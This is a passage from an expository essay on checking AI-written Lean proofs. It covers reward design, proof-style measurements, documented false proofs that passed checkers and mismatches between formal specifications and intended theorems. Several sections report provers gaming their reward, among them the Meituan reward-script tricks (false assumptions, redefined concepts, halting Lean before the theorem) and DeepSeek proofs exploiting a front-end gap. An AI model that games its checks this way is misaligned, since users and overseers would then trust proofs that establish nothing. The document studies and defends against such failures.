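The same checker is therefore much less reliable on hard statements than on easy ones, but people most want an AI prover for the hard ones.

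Reward then makes the false proofs more frequent. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and on a false statement, only attempts that exploit an error can earn a reward. If each round of training doubled the odds of such an attempt, twenty rounds would raise them from one in a million to about even. Real training won't increase the odds this regularly, but it will tend to increase them.

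The system may also be rewarded before it completes a proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), rewards in Lean can come from closing a subgoal, making progress on the remaining goals, or writing an intermediate step that Lean accepts. An error that affects only part of a proof can therefore earn a reward.

Rocq's developers considered kernel bugs unlikely to cause trouble unless someone exploited them in bad faith. Training a model to produce proofs that the kernel accepts undermines that reasoning, because the model can hit a rare bug by accident and then learn to exploit it as reliably as an attacker would. Such training also rewards proofs that exploit a badly written theorem statement, even when the kernel works correctly.

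Some checking errors do much less harm than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, concludes that training stalls or collapses when the model can exploit wrong acceptances. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower final performance when the training budget is fixed. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger have a limited or gradual effect. A kernel bug belongs with the exploitable errors because the text of a proof triggers it, unlike a random memory fault in the computer that runs the kernel.

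Evidence also suggests that training against a checker can go well. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models that produce counterexamples to theorems, with a separate checking program for each theorem. An expert reviewed 177 of the models' counterexamples and agreed with the checking programs on 173. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid. The review traced none of the errors to a faulty checking program and found no sign that the models had learned to exploit one. But a sample of 101 can easily miss an exploit that occurs once in a thousand accepted answers.

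We can still test a witness directly if the property it must satisfy is decidable, as with a factor of 2^67 − 1. The test should stay out of the reward, because otherwise training would also select for outputs that exploit errors in the test.

### What a reward for acceptance leaves out

Even with a perfect checker, a reward for acceptance doesn't favor proofs that are good for extraction. Of the two Lean theorems about a square greater than 1,000, one is proved with the witness 40 and the other by contradiction. Lean accepts both, so both get the same reward, and training favors whichever kind of proof the prover finds more often. Here that may well be the explicit proof, because 40 is easy to guess. When a witness is hard to find, an indirect proof may be easier. The examples a prover can learn from in Mathlib are also mostly classical, since most of the library's multi-step proofs depend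 on the axiom of choice.

The reward is also the same for fast and slow programs. The proof whose program finds square roots by counting up from 0 gets the same reward as the one whose program finds the root of a million in ten steps, and the slower program's proof is simpler to write. Designed search doesn't solve this problem either. Manna and Waldinger's quotient program takes a million steps to divide a million by 1, and their paper leaves open how to steer the search towards a better proof.

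The reward also doesn't depend on how informative the witness is. To prove that some prime exceeds 1,000, a prover could give the smallest prime factor of the 2,568-digit number 1000! + 1 instead of 1,009. That answer is correct and constructive, but a reader who wants the prime itself still has to compute it.

Developers can reward these properties directly by asking for a Lean definition that carries its witness, rejecting it if it is `noncomputable`, and timing the resulting program. But training on each new measurement can produce programs that score well without having the property it was meant to test. If the timing test uses only inputs below 1,000, a program can get a perfect score by storing those answers in a table and running a slow search for everything else. Its proof of correctness would still be valid for every input.

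### Aryal's measurements

Published AI proofs give some idea of what AI systems write in practice. Aryal compares proof terms from 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects with those from Mathlib and two human research projects, one on Carleson's theorem and one on turning a sphere inside out. The size of a proof is the number of steps in its term.

Intermediate claims can make a proof shorter or longer. If a claim has a ten-step proof and the main argument uses it five times, proving it once avoids four more copies of those steps. Stating a claim separately makes the proof slightly longer if the argument uses it only once. Such single-use claims are the main reason so many of the OpenAI proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims.

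The OpenAI proofs also miss useful claims. To measure this, Aryal removed every intermediate claim, looked for pieces that then occurred more than once, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be if it proved each worthwhile piece once and reused it. The third column of the table shows how much of this available compression the authors' own claims achieve:

| Source of the proofs | Larger with their intermediate claims | Compression achieved | Compression achieved, without automation |
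|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by Math Inc's AI | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The last column corrects for automated tactics. A tactic such as `omega`, which settles questions about whole-number arithmetic, generates reasoning steps in the proof term that are often repetitive and that the author can't reorganize. The OpenAI proofs use such tactics 21% of the time, against 4% for Mathlib. Leaving out every proof that uses them narrows the gap, but 55% is still well short of 86%. The surplus of intermediate claims hardly changes. Automation does explain most of the extra length of the OpenAI proofs.

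Mathlib also does better when Aryal compares proofs of similar size, from 30 steps upwards, so the difference isn't only because long proofs are harder to organize. Aryal also compared the mix of steps, such as rewriting an equation or applying a lemma. On this measure, the OpenAI projects are 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random samples of Mathlib are from the rest of it. The figure is still 3.7 when each call to a tactic counts as a single step. Different subject matter might account for some of this, because the comparison of steps doesn't control for it.

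Most proofs can be compressed only a little. The average compression available per proof is about 8% in OpenAI's library and 3% in Mathlib. But Mathlib also has some wasteful proofs, including a 561,653-step computation of the determinant of an 8 × 8 matrix that reuse could cut to 21,052 steps.

### Unfolding a proof to reach its witness

Normalization removes intermediate claims, so these sizes are relevant to how hard it is to get a witness that way. A few Mathlib proofs have hundreds of claims nested inside one another, and fully unfolding them would make them 2^300 to 2^450 times as large. Even 2^300 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write the result down. In theory the growth can be worse. In 1984, the logician George Boolos published an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but could not fit in the physical universe without them.

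We may still be able to extract a witness in such cases. Aryal calculated the exact sizes by storing each distinct piece once and counting its copies, and a program that normalizes proofs can share pieces in the same way. The program can also stop once the last step of the proof infers ∃x A(x) from A(t), because we then have t and only need to compute its value. The proof of A(t) can keep all its intermediate claims, because the kernel accepts them. Neither shortcut helps if normalization gets stuck on a classical axiom or if computing t is too slow.

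The measurements are also little guide to how fast an extracted program would run, because Aryal measured proofs of theorems, which Lean erases before it runs anything. The length of an erased proof doesn't affect the program's speed, and even a short proof can contain a very slow search. Repetition slows a program only if it occurs in the part of a proof that remains as code, and the measurements don't show how often that would happen.

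### Constructions that stay inside one proof

In a second study, *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared four AI-written and two human-written Lean libraries with Mathlib. They counted inline claims, which are intermediate facts that an author proves inside a larger proof, and private declarations, which other files can't use. They also counted instances, which let Lean apply general results to a particular structure automatically.

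| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Private declarations | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 18.7% | 0.8% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 37.1% | 1.2% |

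The AI-written libraries also have longer proofs. Their median proof lengths range from 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols), compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written libraries. In Atlas, 61% of the text belongs to declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib.

Authorship may not be the main cause of the inline claims. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, and these have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. People who want to prove one result rather than build a library seem to write in a similar way. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private and 6.4% are instances, so its purpose doesn't account for those differences. The six libraries differ in age and subject, so Asher and Pellegrino don't try to estimate the effect of authorship itself.

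Inline claims are inconvenient for someone who wants a witness, even when they are constructive. Lean's axiom audit works on named declarations, so it can't show that one claim inside a classical proof avoids the axiom of choice. Other code also can't call a construction that exists only inside a proof. Asher and Pellegrino cite a remark by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz that anyone who needs such a construction later must move it into its own definition. In Atlas, nearly half of the theorems contain at least one inline claim, and almost one in five contain five or more.

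## How have false proofs passed the checker?

When an AI system writes a Lean proof, several programs besides the kernel handle it. The system usually sends the text to an interface program. Lean's front end turns the text into a proof term and passes it to the kernel. A script then reads the result and reports a pass or, during training, a reward. Some proofs also use Lean's compiler for calculations. False proofs have got through at each of these stages. In most recorded cases, the kernel either never received the false proof or correctly accepted something else.

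### Proofs that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a learned prover that DeepSeek released in 2025. At least three of its reported proofs were incomplete. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for university students. Lean normally warns about a gap in a proof, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that in versions before 4.20.0 an error in the front end could suppress the warning. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that Lean then left the theorem out of its records and never sent it to the kernel. DeepSeek's team seems to have checked the proofs only through the Lean REPL, an interface that lets other programs send code to Lean.

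An axiom audit would have exposed these proofs. Lean would have returned an error because the theorem didn't exist, rather than listing `sorryAx`, the axiom that marks a missing part. Rute adds that a tool for rechecking exported proofs would have missed the problem, because there was no theorem to export. Anyone who tried to extract a witness would have noticed at once that the theorem was missing.

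The error continued to affect benchmark scores. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model with Lean 4.15.0, which still had the error. They audited every proof that compiled. The table shows the results on 659 PutnamBench problems, both for independent attempts and for a tree search that favors lines of attack whose proofs compile:

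| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Without the audit, DeepSeek's model would have looked better than Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which solved 36 problems with the same search and 128 attempts. After the audit, DeepSeek's model was well behind. Bodla and Yang found no incomplete proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a third model, Kimina-Prover.

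A different gap in the Lean REPL let through 12 incorrect miniF2F proofs. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes a prover that builds proofs one tactic at a time. The REPL accepted these steps without a kernel check, although Lean rejects the finished proofs. The REPL's developers have since added a kernel check of the whole proof after each step. This stops the false proofs but also rejects some valid ones, because a proof with two branches always looks incomplete from inside either branch. LeanTree avoids this by having the kernel check only what each step adds.

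### A reward check with gaps

The Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter prover with a reward for proving given theorems in Lean. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, its success rate surged. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, traced the surge to the reward script, which checked only that the file compiled and that the target theorem's definition looked right. The model could change everything else in the file. The team sorted the resulting tricks into nine kinds, including adding a false assumption, redefining a concept that the theorem mentions, and making Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem.

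All three tricks work even if the kernel is correct. If the model adds a false assumption, the theorem follows from it, and an axiom audit can reveal the assumption. The audit wouldn't reveal a redefined concept, because the proof is then valid, but for a different theorem.

The team wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem. They added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. To measure the effect, they gave 1,024 training problems to a model trained to step 100 with the old reward and to one trained to step 96 with the repaired reward:

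| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compilation and the check on the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Both of these and the new check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The model trained with the old reward produced 999 proofs that passed the old checks, but 713 of them (71%) failed the new one. The faulty reward inflated the model's score and also led it to produce far fewer proofs that passed every check.

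Repairing the reward reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Of the 702 proofs by the second model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the new one. The other 499 may also include some false proofs, since training now rewards any trick that the new check misses.

Published proofs seem to be more reliable. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited all 635 miniF2F proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B had released for the benchmark sets the audit covered. No proof was incomplete, and the only extra axioms were those that mark reliance on the compiler. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed the strictest audit. The other 11 Kimina proofs relied on the compiler. Rute had counted one incomplete DeepSeek proof on miniF2F, so DeepSeek may have replaced it before this audit. The result may not hold for harder problems, since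 Bodla and Yang found incomplete proofs only on PutnamBench.

Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements, with placeholders where the proofs should be.

### Calculations done by the compiler

The 11 remaining Kimina proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a decidable statement by running compiled code. This is much faster than the ordinary `decide` tactic, which has the kernel do the calculation. But Lean records the compiled code's answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

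The trusted base then includes the whole compiler and any hand-written code that replaces a Lean definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that errors in both have led to proofs of falsity.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that it exploits a function that extracts part of a string. For some extreme inputs, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Lean could therefore prove that the result was empty by ordinary evaluation, and that it wasn't by using `native_decide`, which relies on the compiled code. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

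Trail of Bits found the error while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The kernel had worked correctly, and the axiom audit gave a warning by listing a fourth axiom besides Lean's usual three.

Avoiding `native_decide` protects the theorem from compiler errors, but not an extracted program, because Lean compiles that program with the same compiler. A program that cut strings in this way could have returned a wrong answer even if its correctness proof relied only on the kernel.

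### Errors in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people also found errors in the kernel itself, often with help from AI. An ordinary proof could not have exploited most of them, because Lean's front end would have caught the faulty expression. Exploiting those required a metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that builds definitions or proofs and can pass them directly to the kernel.

Patrick Hulin found one such error with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, a metaprogram could exploit the error only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already interfere in cruder ways. Checking the proof in a separate process, as Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors, avoided the problem.

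Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsity and reported the error, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. According to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), a separate process did not protect against the error this time.

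The two kernels had unrelated errors. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. The old nanoda checked that part but accepted one kind of ill-formed expression. The disproof had an expression of that kind in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. The nanoda error had been public for about a week. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

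De Moura, who created Lean, expected more cases. "This is going to keep happening," he commented, according to a security notice from Openwall (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

The search for errors continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. One of the errors described in Lean's release notes also let a false proof past nanoda. Lean treats all proofs of a claim as equal, so it needs a rule that hides the witness in a proof of an existence claim. In some cases the kernel failed to recognize a proposition as one and skipped this rule. A false proof could then extract the hidden data and derive a contradiction.

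### Accident, training and intent

The 12 incorrect proofs in the LeanTree project were probably accidents. Kripner and colleagues don't describe any training against the REPL, so their prover seems to have come across the gap by trying many steps.

In the DeepSeek and Meituan cases, training rewarded attempts that happened to exploit an error, so such attempts became common. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 671-billion-parameter model on some problems about infinite sizes. Kripner and colleagues suggest that this may be because only the smaller model learned to exploit the front-end error.

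The Collatz disproof and the short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were demonstrations. Lean's notes credit Kumar with discovering the kernel error and showing that one proof could exploit errors in two kernels. Trail of Bits presented its own proof as an obvious joke about a real error.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* that he had seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to (Breitner, 2026). He said there had only been publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Nobody asked DeepSeek's model to exploit the front-end error, but nothing suggests that the model distinguished the proofs that did so from valid ones. A participant in the discussion that Rute started made a similar point: as far as the model was concerned, it was producing correct proofs. The tricks that Wang and colleagues describe mostly exploited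 their reward script, not a bug in Lean. None of these training cases involved an error in the kernel.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The evidence so far is mixed. Bodla and Yang tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover with the same faulty version of Lean, and neither produced a proof that exploited the error. A prover can't learn to use a loophole it never comes across in training. Still, an accepted false proof is just as bad for the user if it was unintended.

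### Rechecking with other kernels

Different checks catch different errors:

| Error | A check that misses it | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end error in DeepSeek's proofs | Rechecking exported proofs | Axiom audit, which finds no such theorem |
| String slicing in compiled code | Checking only that Lean accepts the file | Axiom audit, which lists an extra axiom |
| Kernel error that Hulin found | Checking in the same process | Checking in a separate process |
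| Kernel error in the Collatz disproof | Lean's old kernel in a separate process | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Kernel error that exposed data in proofs | nanoda at the time | lean4lean, according to Lean's developers |

Lean's developers have made it easier to combine these checks. A tool called comparator allows only an approved set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`. Since October 2026, Lean has also included a command, `lake check`, that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, where the project's own programs can't interfere. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter mode that also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

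A second kernel helps most against false proofs that arise by accident. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one false proof in a million. If their errors are unrelated, only one false proof in a trillion will get past both. This calculation doesn't apply when someone looks for a proof that both kernels wrongly accept, as in the Collatz case, or when the kernels share code. The lean4lean kernel had the same error as Lean's own kernel because its code for handling data types was a port of Lean's.

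Paulson (2026), who developed Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checking isn't worthwhile. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also sees the need to store proof terms as part of the problem, because proof assistants that store them seem to put much more into their kernels. Isabelle follows an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the basic rules of inference can create a theorem, so it doesn't need to keep the proof.

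Paulson wrote this on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every error that OpenAI's search found, which weakens the objection. But those errors came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that someone presented as genuine. De Moura also defends proof terms because a kernel can check them in its own process, without relying on the software that built them. Neither design rules out mistakes, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness errors too.

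### A kernel with a consistency proof

Another approach is to prove that a kernel never accepts a contradiction. Breitner's first attempt, in July 2026, was a checker that justified each step in a simple version of set theory. Like a certifying algorithm, it would have supplied evidence for each answer without a proof about the whole checker. It could handle a sizable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

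Breitner then supervised Claude in producing con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, and a proof that the kernel is consistent. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as members of those sets. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold under this interpretation. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set, so it cannot have a proof.

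The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The proof may also need more than the usual axioms of set theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 translation of a related type theory into set theory. In addition to the usual axioms, that translation needed a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

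Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so in principle an error in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the run-time system, which includes the code for large integers. A consistent kernel can also accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody intended to prove.

Breitner addresses the compiler problem with con-ron, an AI-written Rust translation of con-leche that comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share an error, so passing both kernels is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than passing one.

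Even with its added safety, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it. But some AI-written projects are now far larger than Mathlib, including one of more than 50 million lines. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to such sizes.

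These tools also help only if people run them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which included some Lean code. In mid-November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on that code.

### What a false proof does to the witness

If a prover can exploit a kernel error to prove a contradiction, it can "prove" that any value is a valid witness. Suppose the specification requires a number whose square exceeds 1,000, with the type `{ n : Nat // 1000 < n * n }`. The prover could return 7 with a false proof that 1,000 < 49. Lean would compile the definition, and the program would return 7. An audit can reveal a contradiction that comes from a bad axiom, but it may miss one that comes from a kernel error.

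The witness is still easy to reject, because anyone can check that the square of 7 is 49 without trusting Lean, the prover or the proof.

The test that checks a witness must not come from the same untrusted source as the witness. A prover that can derive a contradiction can use it to build a `Decidable` instance that marks 1,000 < 49 as true, as easily as it can invent the witness. Using a separate program to do the multiplication avoids this.

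With a sound test, `Nat.find` never returns a wrong number, even if the proof of existence is false, because it tests every candidate. But if no number passes the test, the program searches forever.

A test may not expose a false proof if the property isn't decidable, as with a starting number whose Collatz sequence supposedly never reaches 1. We would then have to rely on the kernels alone.

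## Can a valid witness answer the wrong question?

A witness can pass every check and still be useless, because the specification may not match what the person wanted. Here is a Lean sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be sorted:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : { m : List Nat // m.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

The condition `m.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element of m is larger than a later one. The function ignores its input and returns the empty list, which meets the condition because it has no elements. Lean compiles it, and the audit lists no axioms. An inconsistent axiom produced the same program in an earlier example, but here every step is sound. A run-time check against this specification would also pass, because the empty list is sorted.

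To rule out wrong answers, we have to add conditions. In the table, the input is [3, 1, 3], and each row adds a condition to those above it:

| Condition on the output | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| It is sorted | [] |
| It is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Each of its elements occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Each element of the input occurs in it | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

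The last condition makes the output a permutation of the input, which leaves [1, 3, 3] as the only possible answer.

Real specifications have similar gaps. DeepSeek released a benchmark called ProverBench along with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One of its problems is to show that, for any real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers (p, q) satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². In the forum discussion that Rute (2025) started in *ProverBench*, Niels Voss pointed out that the formal version requires a pair for each n but lets a prover reuse the same one. For α = π, the pair (3, 1) works every time, because π − 3 is less than 1. (The original problem has a mistake of its own, since it fails for α = −2.)

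The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about how densely spheres can fill space. The intended theorem has an error term with one constant for all packings, but the formal theorem allows a different constant for each packing. A witness for the formal theorem is therefore a rule that assigns a number to every packing, instead of the single number that the intended theorem requires.

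### Preconditions that no input satisfies

Suppose someone wants a program that computes the square roots of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 but declares the input x to be a natural number. No natural number lies in that range, so there is no input on which a program could be wrong, and even one that always returns 7 meets the specification.

The benchmark miniF2F contained a problem like this, called mathd_algebra_275. It gives the equation (11^(1/4))^(3x − 3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (11^(1/4))^(6x + 2), which is 121/25. But in the Lean version, the 1/4 was a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the equation became 1 = 1/5, which no x satisfies.

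DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from this equation. The same proof would have worked if the stated answer had been 7. Thomas Zhu, who found the mistake, suggested that the model may have learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. Kimina-Prover did not find the contradiction.

An axiom audit can't reveal this mistake, because the impossible equation is a hypothesis of the theorem. It would have revealed a related mistake in ProverBench, where about a third of the problems used axioms. One problem concerned a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. It stated this condition as an axiom, which applied it to every linear function of the same type, including the one that is always 0. Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from the axiom in one line.

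### The Goldbach experiment

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted a mistake to test whether checking would catch it. The experiment used a version of Goldbach's conjecture in which every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 5 − 3 is 2 but 3 − 5 is 0. Karazoupis replaced p + q = n with a condition that amounts to (p + q) − n = 0, which holds whenever p + q is less than or equal to n. The pair (3, 3) therefore satisfies the formal statement for every even n from 6 upwards.

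Karazoupis kept Lean's usual definitions of prime numbers and arithmetic, added no axioms and left no gaps in the proof. The proof passed all six kernel checks run by the online version of comparator. This result was correct, because the formal statement is true.

Evaluating the witness shows the mistake. For n = 20, the proof supplies 3 and 3, which add up to 6. A correct answer would be 3 and 17, or 7 and 13. Karazoupis tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even targets, and it failed on all of them except 6.

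Karazoupis's test caught the error because it compared p + q with n, as the original conjecture requires. If we instead copy the formal condition into the test and run it in Lean, 6 − 20 is 0 and the pair passes for every target. A witness test can therefore check a specification as well as a proof, but only if someone bases the test on what the specification was meant to say.

The experiment was an easy case. Karazoupis knew where the mistake was, and one addition was enough to expose it with almost any target. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture that uses the same pair for every number would also make any reader suspicious. A witness that is a quantum measurement, as in the MIP\* = RE project, would be harder to evaluate.

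### How often formal statements are wrong

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository contained 3,604 formal statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to wrong statements (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, 2026). The share of statements that were wrong may not be 14% (511 out of 3,604), because one statement may need several corrections, one correction may cover several statements, and some mistakes may remain.

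Browning and colleagues' own project gives a clearer rate. They spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand, and then reviewed each one in depth. AI models audited the statements afterwards:

| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| The paper omitted an assumption, which made its theorem false | 7 |
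| The Lean statement was wrong | 11 |

So 22% of these statements were still wrong after specialists had written and reviewed them. Most of the omissions in the papers were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't include the main theorem. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. *The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels had accepted all 26, but the check found thirteen statements on the site's pages that claimed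 more than the files prove.

A mistake that makes a statement too strong usually does less harm than one that makes it too weak. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof of it. The mistake wastes the prover's time but doesn't lead anyone to a false belief.

Statements that are too weak are easier to prove, so they make up a larger share of the proved statements than of all the statements attempted. Suppose that 5 of 100 statements meant to be hard are trivial by mistake, and that a prover solves all 5 but only 10 of the other 95. Then a third of its accepted proofs establish something other than the intended theorem.

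### The Navier-Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for solving this problem. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof meets the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000. But that statement allows the solver to add an external force, and OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived one, while most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force.

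Here mathematicians wrote the specification and it was public for 26 years, yet it allowed an answer that many mathematicians found uninteresting. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the version with a force, didn't see this as a defect, because every known fluid is under some external force. But Howlett also reports that later in September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to a fluid with no external force.

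Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) don't dispute the theorem, but they show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't follow OpenAI's written proof, so Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

One example is a lemma about solving an equation whose input is a function F. In the written version, bounding the first m derivatives of the solution requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version requires m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. In a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the written and Lean versions differ in both the formula and the method of proof.

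The extra derivative is harmless in the Lean proof because F has derivatives of every order. But someone who applied the paper's stronger estimate to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would be relying on a claim that Lean hadn't checked. Similarly, a kernel checks the witness in the formal proof, not a different witness described in the accompanying paper.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. If the only goal is a proof that Lean accepts, this repair counts as success, and the user may never learn that the original was wrong.

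### How much a person has to read

To check that a formal theorem makes the intended claim, a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions, which can be short. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean code for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statement files 55.6 KB, or 0.263% of the total. One of the longer statements, for a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups, is 223 lines long.

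Reading those lines takes expertise, however. The statement files contain 218 custom definitions, which the reader has to compare with the standard concepts. The statement of a result about the difficulty of a computing problem uses custom definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Checking the Connes statement requires knowledge of both Lean and the theory of von Neumann algebras, which few people have. OpenAI's own records describe the development as "agent-reviewed".

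The Connes result was disputed within a day. A critic argued that the groups in the proof fail one of the conjecture's conditions, and others found an apparent error in the criticism. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that reading the statement can't settle such a dispute. But they report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition, with its standard definition. If that is right, the accepted proof already shows that the groups satisfy the condition, unless the kernel made an error. An expert still needs to check the other definitions. For example, one covers only some of a group's possible representations, which may or may not matter.

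Other statements are much longer. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions written by AI, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have checked all the relevant definitions.

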